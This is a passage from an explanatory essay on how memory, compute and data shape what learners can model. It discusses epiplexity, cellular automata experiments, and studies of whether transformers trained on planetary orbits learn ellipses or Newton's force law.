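| 2 | 0.81 bits | 9% |
| 1 | 0 bits | 100% |

The memory for six states follows from the source's probabilities, and the other figures are Still and Crutchfield's. With two states, the model essentially records whether the last digit was a 1, which is the most useful distinction because a 1 makes the next digit certain. A third state separates a single 0 from a longer run. Later splits separate pasts with nearly the same forecasts, such as 3/8 and 2/5. Going from four states to six takes about half a bit more memory and recovers only 0.5% of the predictive information. Splits beyond six add nothing for pasts of this length. So extra memory refines a learner's categories only until they capture the structure relevant to its task.

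How soon this happens depends on the source. For a fair coin, one state is enough however much memory the learner has. For a source that repeats 0011 forever, Still and colleagues find that four states capture all the predictive information and two capture half, so each bit of predictive information requires a full bit of memory. They also study a source that repeatedly emits two coin tosses followed by a digit showing whether they differ. The best forecaster for this source needs a separate state for each of the eight possible three-digit pasts, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

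The relevant structure also depends on the question. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, describe a source with three causal states for predicting its future but four for reconstructing its past.

With limited data, extra states may reflect only sampling error. Still and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much predictive information each state would seem to add by chance. For 100 binary digits and futures two digits long, the estimate is about 0.023 bits per state. With this correction, their method finds the right number of states for the source in which a 1 always follows a 0. The third state in the table above adds only about 0.01 bits, so by the same formula a learner would need more than 200 digits before that state was worth adding.

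Using short pasts and futures can also mislead. For a source in which 1s always come in blocks of even length, Still and colleagues used pasts of three digits and futures of two, which contain only 27% of the predictive information. They obtained a curved trade-off and suggested that such curvature reveals natural levels of detail. Marzen and Crutchfield recalculated the trade-off exactly and found a straight line, with no intermediate levels. For the source in the table, they found that short sequences give a good estimate of the total predictive information but greatly understate the number of fine distinctions.

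### Two hidden states, infinitely many forecasts

If the observer can see the whole past, the source in the table has infinitely many causal states, because every count of 0s gives a different forecast. Yet the mechanism that produces the digits is tiny. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, describe it as a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between internal states that an observer can't see. It has two states:

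- In state A, it emits a 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability.
- In state B, it either emits a 0 and stays in B or emits a 1 and returns to A, again with equal probability.

This matches the forecasts above. After a 1 followed by i 0s, the machine is in B with probability i/(i + 1), and it emits a 1 from B half the time.

The machine needs one bit of memory to store its state, but an exact forecaster needs 2.71 bits on average and infinitely many states. The forecaster needs more because a 0 emitted from A doesn't reveal whether the machine stayed in A or moved to B. She therefore has to keep track of the hidden state's probability, which changes with every additional 0.

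Marzen and Crutchfield call both models "minimally complex", but by different definitions. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) explains that causal states are the smallest set only among models in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state, a condition the two-state machine doesn't meet. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) notes that machines that don't meet it can be substantially smaller than the set of causal states, but that using one requires a probability distribution over its hidden states.

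So the best categories for forecasting can differ from the most compact generator. The infinite set of categories still has a short description. "Count the 0s since the last 1 and apply the formula" is about as short as the description of the machine, and like Cassirer's rule for continuing the number series, it produces endless distinctions. But the forecaster needs more memory to apply it, since the number it has to store grows with the run of 0s.

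Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, studied binary sources in which the next digit depends only on the last one. They found that the amounts of memory needed for prediction and generation differ most when the digits are almost independent, so that knowing the last digit barely helps to predict the next.

Feng and Meng show how much memory an approximate forecaster needs. In one of their examples, an alarm goes off 10% of the time in one hidden condition and 90% of the time in the other, and the condition has a one-in-five chance of changing at each step. An observer can round her probability for the hidden condition and still answer questions about the future accurately, however far ahead they look. To keep the error within ε, she needs a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε), so a finite set of categories is enough in practice.

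Generating the future can take more memory. If a model predicts one symbol at a time, draws it at random and updates its memory using only that symbol, its rounding errors add up, and generating T symbols requires memory proportional to log(T/ε). The model doesn't need this extra memory if it draws a hidden condition once, keeps it private and runs the original two-state process from there. Its output then no longer reveals its internal state, so an observer still has to work with probabilities.

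## What more running time does to the best description

The forecasters in the last section had limited memory but unlimited time for each calculation. For a learner with a deadline, the shortest description of its data may take too long to run, so it needs the shortest one it can run in time. Finzi and colleagues define that description and study how it changes with the time allowed.

### The best program that finishes in time

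They keep the two-part code but allow only programs that finish within T steps. Each program P is a model that assigns probabilities to strings. Given a string, it has to return that string's probability within T steps. Given a supply of random bits, it has to produce a string with the right probabilities, again within T steps. For data X from a random source, the best program is the one that minimises

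|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits it takes to record the data for someone who already has P. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call |P| the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), and the other term the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

A record of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that treats every string as equally likely does as well as any other, and all of the record's bits are leftover. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little epiplexity and very few leftover bits. Data have high epiplexity only if a long program saves more bits than it takes to write down.

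The smallest sum of the two parts can't rise when T rises. Any program that finishes within a thousand steps also finishes within a million, so a longer time limit can add programs to choose from but removes none, and the previous smallest sum is still achievable.

This argument doesn't determine how the total divides. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) describes how the model might grow and then shrink. With little time, an observer treats the data as noise. With more time, she notices recurring patterns and stores them in a library. With even more time, she works out the short rule that generates the data and discards the library. The bit counts below are invented, and the third row adds a short but inaccurate rule.

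| Best program at each deadline, shortest deadline first | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every digit as a coin toss | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 |
| Use a library of patterns | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Run a short approximate rule | 400 | 5,500 | 5,900 |
| Run the exact rule | 600 | 3,000 | 3,600 |

The total falls at every step, but the epiplexity rises, falls and rises again. The time-bounded entropy also rises once. The approximate rule leaves 500 more bits unexplained than the library does, but its program is 1,600 bits shorter, so its total is lower.

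The split can also be fragile, because two programs with almost the same total may divide it very differently. For example, a record of coin flips can go either in the model or in the list of leftovers. Noguer i Alonso therefore takes the shortest program whose total is within a fixed tolerance of the minimum, and he bases his main results on the total rather than the split.

### Noise that disappears with unlimited time

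The pseudorandom generator from the first section is the extreme case of data that look different to observers with different amounts of computing time. Suppose its secret key has 256 random bits and its output has a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can try all 2²⁵⁶ keys, so she can describe the output with just the generator's program, perhaps a few thousand bits, and the 256-bit key.

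Finzi and colleagues prove that the same output is almost pure noise to any polynomial-time observer, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Its time-bounded entropy is within a few bits of the full million, and its epiplexity is close to the minimum.

The proof shows that any program that could substantially compress the generator's outputs could also break the generator. Suppose a fast program could encode the outputs in 100 fewer bits than their length, on average. Anyone could then test a string by checking whether the program shortens it by at least t bits. Because there are few short codes, at most one string in 2ᵗ can pass, so truly random strings rarely do. But by definition, no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish a secure generator's outputs from random strings, so those outputs must pass almost as rarely. Adding up the chances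 for every t gives an average saving of about one bit at most, so the supposed program can't exist. A longer model would therefore save almost nothing, which is why the epiplexity is so low.

The same reasoning shows that these data never go through a library stage. Noguer i Alonso points out that any fast library of patterns that saved bits would break the generator. The rise and fall he describes requires data with patterns that are easy to spot and a rule that is hard to recover, such as the coarsely rounded output of a chaotic system. With more running time, the best description of pseudorandom data changes directly from one that treats them as noise to one that uses the key.

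The generator runs quickly, but it doesn't count as a fast model of its own output, because the definition requires a model both to produce samples and to compute the probability of a given string within the time limit. The generator can produce samples in time, but it can't compute a string's probability in time, because that means finding out whether any key produces the string. The two-state machine in the last section was also easier to run than to forecast, though its forecaster lacked memory rather than time.

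All this assumes that secure generators exist, a standard conjecture in cryptography. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity for polynomial-time observers, but the guaranteed amount grows only with the logarithm of the data's length, so squaring the length only doubles it. The evidence for large amounts of learnable structure comes from experiments.

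### Three rules of eight bits each

The experiments use elementary cellular automata, the family of eight-bit rules that includes Wolfram's Rule 30. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the two quantities were estimated from neural networks. One method uses the loss curve, which shows how many bits the network needs to encode each new piece of data during training. The area between this curve and its final level estimates how much the network has learned. For coin tosses the curve stays flat, and for a trivial pattern it drops at once, so the area is small in both cases. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

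A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to send those samples to someone who already has the student. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets the same way. The cellular automaton results below use the student-teacher method.

| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
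|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | The same as its left neighbour, but reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | Close to the maximum | Close to zero |
| 54 | Reversed if at least one neighbour is on, otherwise unchanged | Medium | High |

Rule 15 has a shortcut because each step moves the pattern one place to the right and inverts every cell. After 48 steps the inversions cancel out, leaving the original pattern 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, made no progress on Rule 30, and kept improving slowly on Rule 54. The programs that generate the three datasets are practically the same length, but Rule 15's data contained almost nothing to learn, Rule 30's almost nothing learnable, and Rule 54's a great deal to learn.

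The result for Rule 30 applies only to transformers, although the definition covers all programs. Running Rule 30 on the whole test set takes about five billion cell updates, far less arithmetic than even the smallest networks in the experiment use to make their predictions. A short program that ran the rule would therefore meet every time limit in the experiment and leave nothing unexplained. Under the definition, Rule 30's outputs are hardly random at these budgets. They appear random when a transformer has to predict the final row without working through the rows in between, probably because it has too few layers (nine at most) to carry out 48 steps in sequence.

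A variant shows how a predictor can need a longer program than the process that produced its data. The researchers ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, there are 2ʰ possible starting rows, so the best prediction leaves h bits of uncertainty. The networks reached this limit, but the training compute they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they tried every setting of the hidden cells and eliminated those that didn't fit the output so far. Epiplexity rose as well. The process that produced the data only applies a rule and hides some cells, while the network also has to infer the hidden cells.

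### When running the rule becomes affordable

Rule 54 produces small patterns, often called gliders, that travel along the row and collide. An observer who lacks the computing time to run the rule can still predict a good deal by recognising the gliders, noting their speeds and learning what happens when they meet.

Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row 64 steps ahead. For the networks that predicted this row directly, the total description length fell and the epiplexity rose as compute increased. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the networks were learning to recognise more kinds of glider and collision.

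Other networks, called looped networks, wrote out intermediate rows before the final one. The version that succeeded wrote 16 rows, each four steps after the one before, ending with the final row. The intermediate rows counted towards both the running time and the description length. With little compute, the looped networks did worse than the direct ones. Past a compute threshold, they suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the networks had learned to run the simple rule.

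The spacing of the rows fits this explanation. A cell's state four steps later depends on nine cells, which can form 512 patterns. Eight steps later it depends on 17 cells, which can form 131,072. Networks that wrote two, four or eight rows had to jump at least eight steps at a time, and they had no advantage over direct prediction. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these longer jumps were still so hard that the savings didn't make up for the extra rows.

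But the researchers inferred all this from description lengths and didn't report examining the networks to see what they computed. They also supplied the intermediate rows during training, so the looped networks didn't have to discover that working step by step was a good idea. If the researchers had tested only direct prediction, they might have seen just a steady rise in epiplexity.

With more compute, the network in this experiment tracked the row in finer detail but with a much shorter model, so "finer" alone doesn't describe the change in its concepts well. A glider is a coarse object because it groups many configurations that move alike, and a network that relies on gliders needs a long list of them. A network that runs the rule has to track every cell, but its model no longer needs to include gliders.

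Chess may have a similar threshold, but at a running time no one can reach. A short program can in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. The best strategy contains little information for an observer with unlimited time, but a lot for any real player.

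A learner that can't follow a system in detail may learn its overall statistics instead. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system whose long-run states form the shape of a butterfly. The model had to predict the system's state far enough ahead that a small initial error would grow about ten-trillion-fold. Giving it the starting state made almost no difference to its loss. But it did learn the butterfly shape, a good coarse-grained description of where the system spends its time.

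### More compute on natural data

Finzi and colleagues regard Rule 54 as an unusual case because a much simpler description was available. For natural data such as text and images, they expect more compute, within realistic limits, to reveal more structure. Simulating the physics behind a photograph might give a shorter program, but no physically possible observer would have enough compute to run it.

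Their expectation rests on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many trained networks. For a network with N parameters trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss per token is roughly

L = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β,

where E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other constants depend on the kind of data. With typical values for language, and while compute is scarce, the estimated epiplexity grows in proportion to T^0.19. The part of the leftover that could still be removed shrinks in proportion to T^−0.07. Ten times as much compute therefore yields about 55% more structure and removes about 15% of the removable leftover.

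For a fixed dataset, this growth levels off. Suppose the learner wants the shortest description of a dataset of 𝒟 tokens and has already trained on D tokens of the same kind. Further training lowers the loss a little. This saves that amount on each of the 𝒟 tokens in the dataset. It also lengthens the model, because the loss curve now has a lower final level, and the area above that level grows by the same amount for each of the D tokens seen so far. Training is therefore worthwhile as long as D is less than 𝒟, and after that it adds more to the model than it saves. With unlimited compute, the estimated epiplexity approaches

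S = (β/(1 − β)) × D₀^β × 𝒟^(1−β).

With the constants that Finzi and colleagues use for language, a trillion tokens would yield at most about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of structure, roughly 3% of the total description length. Doubling the dataset would raise that limit by about 64%. Past a certain point, then, a learner needs more data as well as more compute to build a richer model.

These figures come from extrapolating smooth curves, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their more general argument also assumes smoothly diminishing returns. That assumption excludes sudden improvements like the one with Rule 54. So the theory describes what happens if more running time doesn't allow a simpler description, but it can't predict whether more time will allow one.

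Chess records provide some direct evidence that extra compute reveals structure. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same games written in two orders, with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first is harder, because the network has to predict moves that could have led to it. The two orders gave similar results with little compute, but with more compute the harder order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. Networks trained on the harder order were later better at judging which side was winning, and equally good at solving chess puzzles.

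It is less certain that high epiplexity generally means useful structure. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained separate networks on five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. The estimated epiplexity of the text correlated strongly with the networks' average score on seven other tasks (r = 0.88), but five data points are very few. They also built a method that chooses training data for its expected epiplexity. In networks with 1.3 billion parameters, it produced a small but encouraging gain, raising the average score from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best rival method.

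### A short program that nobody can find

In the definition of epiplexity, T limits how long the best program may run, but not how long anyone may spend looking for it. This matters even when the data always consist of the same pseudorandom string, made with the same key. The best program then includes the key, so it is short and fast, but someone without the key has no realistic way of finding this program. If the generator instead picks a new key every time, no fixed program can contain the right one.

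Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ(x), raises the same difficulty. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, so every output of a fast generator counts as simple. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable, because one can run every program up to a given length for t steps and see which ones print x. The step limit cuts off programs that never halt, but there are still far too many programs to try, with about 10⁷⁷ candidates of 256 bits.

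A cleverer search might avoid trying every program. *The program is still there* (2026) explains when this is possible. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, some strings have short, fast programs that polynomial-time searches fail to find. For example, a string of a million bits might have a program of little more than a thousand bits. If instead P = NP, so that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, an efficient search could build the program one bit at a time. At each step, it would check whether the bits so far begin a program that works.

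Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard" to compute on average, which means that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong for at least a small share of strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets this hardness as a limit on access to information, since a string determines its description length but no efficient procedure can reliably recover that length.

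If one-way functions exist, the theorem implies that no efficient method finds the shortest fast program for every kind of data. But the theorem concerns the exact value of Kᵗ for strings chosen at random. Nearly all such strings are almost incompressible, so an algorithm that always guesses the full length is nearly always close. The theorem doesn't imply that orbits or texts are among the hard cases, so scientific laws may still be feasible to find, as Kepler's ellipse was.

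Rule 30 is easier to run than to reverse. Finzi and colleagues found that transformers predicted the row eight steps ahead as well as any predictor could, but remained short of the best possible performance when recovering the earlier row from the later one. Noguer i Alonso notes that in finance, a price series might have a short generating program that nobody can discover before the market changes.

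The practical estimates of epiplexity do count some of the search. For a network with N parameters, training on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying the result to a dataset of 𝒟 tokens takes about 2N𝒟. The budget covers both:

6ND + 2N𝒟 ≤ T.

This single T therefore combines running time with training compute, which the formal definition doesn't include. It still leaves out much of the work. The researchers trained networks of many widths and depths to find the best one, but T includes only the compute for that one. When a student learns from a teacher, T also leaves out the teacher's training.

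### Separate budgets for model size and running time

A single budget also doesn't distinguish a large network that answers at once from a small one that works for a long time. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) set separate limits on parameters (C) and on computation at the time of use (T). The best program must then satisfy both limits, and the two parts of its description become S_{C,T} and H_{C,T}.

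The total still can't rise if one or both limits increase and neither decreases, because every program allowed before is still allowed. But this isn't guaranteed if one limit increases while the other decreases. For example, a developer who compensates for a larger network by giving it less time per question may end up with a longer description of the same data.

Liu and colleagues expect different failures depending on which limit stays fixed. If the number of parameters is fixed while the data grow richer, the network eventually cannot store the new abstractions, and its loss stops falling. If running time is fixed, the network may have learned enough to solve a problem but run out of time before it finishes reasoning. The looped networks on Rule 54 show why running time matters, since a simple rule was useful only to a network with enough time to apply it repeatedly.

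In an experiment on short programming problems, they varied the size of the language model that learned from the data. As the models grew, the estimated epiplexity rose and then fell. This resembles the Rule 54 result. They suggest that the largest models memorised the answers instead of learning structure, which is almost the reverse of the explanation Finzi and colleagues gave for Rule 54.

That explanation is doubtful, because a two-part code counts memorised answers as part of the model, which should make the model longer. The larger models may also have had less to learn, since the experiment used language models that already had some training. A falling estimate could mean that a model had found a simpler rule, had memorised the data, or already knew the material. Liu and colleagues warn that the measure is not yet widely validated.

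Noguer i Alonso divides the budget further, into training, evaluation, memory, search, delay and cost. One budget then counts as larger than another only if it is at least as large in every respect, so many pairs of learners can't be ranked. If one learner has more parameters and the other has more running time, we can't use the argument that more resources can't lengthen the best description to tell which learner's description will be shorter.

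## Learning orbits: when transformers fit curves and when they find forces

A transformer is limited by its context length, the number of tokens it can read at once, as well as by its size and running time. When it reads the record of an orbit, the tokens are coordinates instead of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention combines information from the current token with information from earlier ones. The last layer predicts what comes next, and the network can add this prediction to the record and continue. A longer context gives the network more memory of the past, measured in stored bits.

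Planetary motion is a convenient test of how a network uses that memory, because there are two compact ways to predict an orbit. The network can fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along it, which is Kepler's method. It can also work out the current force on the planet and use that to calculate the next step, which is Newton's method.

### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

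In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets and a star with half to five times the Sun's mass. The simulation left out the planets' pulls on each other, so every planet moved on an ellipse. The researchers wrote each system as a sequence of positions, either a week or six months apart, and generated 10 million sequences totaling 20 billion tokens.

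The network predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that the predictions account for all of the variation. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays put.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, using about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law these predictions implied.

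Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them. Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends only on the planet's mass. Three of the five did not include distance.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test system in the training data. Only the distance changes within a system, so one known value is enough in principle to calculate all the others. As a control, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times. So the procedure can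 find the law when the predictions follow it. But the control's task was easier, because the network had to work out the velocities and the star's mass from a list of positions.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might fail on it for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in some ways and not others. A network that has learned to represent a solar system by its masses, positions and velocities should use them when it extrapolates.

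The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler case, where an agent moves left or right, or stays put, on a line of five positions. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of these moves, and its top prediction for the next move was always legal. They then tested whether it kept track of the agent's position:

1. They tossed a coin for each position to label it 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 examples of move sequences, each with the label of the position where it ended.
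3. They had the copy label new sequences.
4. They repeated this with fresh coin tosses until they had 100 copies.
5. They checked how often the copies gave matching labels to sequences that ended at the same position, and different labels to sequences that ended at different positions.

The transformer scored 0.48 for matching and 0.68 for distinguishing, on a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect). It had learned which moves were legal but did not rely consistently on the agent's position.

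For orbits, the labels were numbers calculated from the masses, positions and velocities. Two solar systems are never in exactly the same state, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly. If the network extrapolated from the state, it would give similar answers whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states, or different answers when the states were similar. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of heuristics rather than one law.

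Their results for the board game Othello suggest what such heuristics might look like. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal next moves right. With the probe, they found that networks of several designs tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. This coarse-graining drops information needed to predict further ahead. Two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones later, so they would belong to different causal states.

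### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and made every bin a separate token. Each token starts with a random embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins are initially no more related than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

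The network learned this only in part. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear formula to recover each bin's coordinate from its embedding in the published network, and the best fit had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit recovered with this formula broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space can't measure distances reliably, and so can't compute a force that depends on distance.

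To find out what improves the map, they trained small transformers on a simpler motion, a point oscillating along a line. The map's shortfall from perfection followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. With 16 times as many bins, a network would need about 25 times as much data for an equally good map. Wider embeddings helped only up to about eight numbers per token. In a test with the original 7,000 bins, embeddings of 768 numbers were no better than embeddings of 32, and extra data brought diminishing returns. Cutting the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically.

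So finer bins made the structure of space harder to learn, because the network had to discover separately how each bin related to the others. But wide bins can hide evidence against a wrong model, such as Kepler's discrepancy of eight minutes of arc. Liu and colleagues found that an intermediate number of bins was best for predicting orbits, and that this number increased with the amount of data.

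A network can avoid bins by reading coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues show that when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried. Without noise, bins could do better when data were plentiful, as in the original experiment.

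### Ellipses from a hundred positions, forces from two

Better coordinates alone didn't produce Newton's solution. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on single planets orbiting a star whose pull always had the same strength, and varied the context length. A context of two positions is a natural choice because Newton's mechanics needs only the current position **r** and the previous one to calculate the next. If the star's pull has a strength of 1 and the time between observations is Δt, then

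next ≈ 2**r** − previous − (Δt)² × **r**/r³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends it towards the star. For example, suppose a planet circles the star at a distance of 1, with Δt = 0.2, as in the experiment. From the positions (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as the next position. The exact position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

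The researchers then checked how well a linear formula could recover two sets of quantities from the network's internal activity. One set described the ellipse (its length, width and orientation) and the other described the force. The table gives the best R² from any layer.

| Context length | Ellipse | Force | Error in predicted orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | about 0.9 | Lower |
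| 2 positions | about 0.9 | 0.999 | Higher |

At lengths in between, a longer context made the network steadily more like Kepler and less like Newton.

The network with the longer memory learned the less general solution but was better at the task it was trained for. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. If each of two positions is off by about 0.01, the straight-line part of the formula turns this into an error of about 0.022 in the next position, whereas errors partly cancel when a network fits an ellipse to a hundred positions. For planets alone, an ellipse also needed fewer bits in the earlier count.

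The ellipse is also a compact description. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two ways to predict where Mars will appear in the sky: fitting a smooth curve to the recorded angles, and calculating the angles from an orbit with a few adjustable parameters. Although Liu and colleagues call their long-context network a curve-fitter, it resembles the second method more than the first. Both of their networks seem to have found structure, but an ellipse applies to fewer cases than a force law does.

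A network that can read a hundred positions can ignore 98 of them, so Newton's solution remained available and the result doesn't mean that memory prevents a network from finding forces. Training led to a different solution. On Rule 54, the looped networks needed extra running time before a simple rule became useful, while here the researchers obtained one by taking memory away.

They also knew in advance how much of the planet's past to take away. Two positions are enough only because every star in these simulations pulled equally hard. In the data used by Vafa and colleagues, the stars had different masses, so a network would need at least a third position to calculate how sharply the path was bending. When the star is fixed, the force depends only on the planet's current position, so a network could represent that force perfectly and still make wrong predictions around a heavier star.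 Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) think the original network may have learned more than the test revealed. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its weights instead of fine-tuning them, and trained only a linear formula to predict the force from one of its deeper layers. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A similar formula applied directly to the positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done much of the computation. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

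They found that fine-tuning had changed mainly the deeper layers, where it weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which contained only one star mass and a narrow range of forces, so the network could reduce its error through shortcuts that didn't need speed or distance. This may well explain the poor force predictions for our solar system. It doesn't explain the five inconsistent formulas as easily, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with a wide range of star masses.

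The result also weakens the claim that a transformer with a poor map of space can't find forces. Liu and colleagues measured the map in the embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Internò and colleagues found that the force became easier to read in deeper layers, so the network may have partly corrected the map by then.

Still, being able to read a force from a network doesn't show that the network has learned a force law. The best formula that Internò and colleagues recovered was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and the other candidates they list don't contain 1/r². The average error was about 25%. A quantity can also be readable from a network that doesn't use it to make predictions, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour instead. A more decisive experiment would change the encoded force inside a frozen network and check whether the predicted orbit changes to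 match.

### When the data leave the law open

Sometimes no learner can find the law because the data don't contain enough information to identify it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance. Suppose both pulls equal 1 at a distance of 1. A planet that starts there at the right speed follows the same circle under either law and reaches every point at the same time. Even a perfect recording of that orbit, of any length, gives no information about which of the two laws is at work.

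A different experiment can tell the two laws apart. If the planet is released from rest at a distance of 2, gravity pulls it with a strength of 1/4 and the spring with a strength of 2. After 0.4 units of time, the two laws predict distances that differ by 0.138. If a measurement has a typical error of 0.1, a single release identifies the right law about 75% of the time, and the average of ten releases does so more than 98% of the time. Yuan and Liu set a budget for experiments but not for model size or training compute, because a larger model or more training can't make up for a missing observation.

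The networks trained on orbits had better data than this. Many of their orbits were stretched ellipses, which cover a range of distances from the star. A spring-like pull would put the star at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus, so the two laws could be told apart from the data. But fitting an ellipse predicts such orbits as well as using a force does, and nothing in the task favoured the force.

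In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu, first author on *From Kepler to Newton*, suggests training on more varied tasks. A geometric description works for planets but fails for chaotic motion, whereas Newton's laws cover both. He prefers this to a strict limit on context, which would harm tasks that need long memory, such as generating consistent video. A compromise would be to restrict some of the network's attention to the recent past.

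Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, provides some evidence that variety helps. Park trained transformers on questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving them the coordinates. Networks trained on one type of question arranged the cities internally in quite different ways, while those trained on two or three types arranged them much more alike, even when the networks had no question type in common. The networks could not learn one task, deciding whether two line segments cross, on its own, but they could learn it alongside any other.

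But shared structure didn't guarantee that a network could use new facts across tasks. When Park fine-tuned a network trained on all seven tasks to add 100 invented cities, examples involving angles helped it use the new cities in the other tasks, but examples involving distances didn't. Fine-tuning on a single quantity can therefore mislead us about what a network has learned, which is a reason to be cautious about the force test too.

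### Systems built to find laws

Researchers had built systems to discover physical laws well before these experiments. Wu and Tegmark described an early one, the "AI physicist", in 2019. Liu and colleagues place it among systems that rely on strong assumptions to recover laws, for instance that the law has few terms or obeys certain symmetries. Another is SINDy, a 2016 method that builds an equation by selecting terms from a list of candidates.

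The closest comparison is a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues. Vafa and colleagues report that it recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a neural network with Newton's laws of motion built in. The network still had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance, but it didn't have to learn to look for forces.

Assumptions like these give the learner a language in which the law is short, and this greatly narrows the search. They help only if somebody has already chosen a suitable language. Limiting the context to two positions is a weaker assumption of the same sort, since it requires only that the recent past be enough.

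### What orbits can't settle about general models

Large general models have been trained on physics textbooks and many kinds of task, and they can write programs. A network trained only on orbits has none of these advantages, so its failure to find a force is only weak evidence that a general model couldn't find one.

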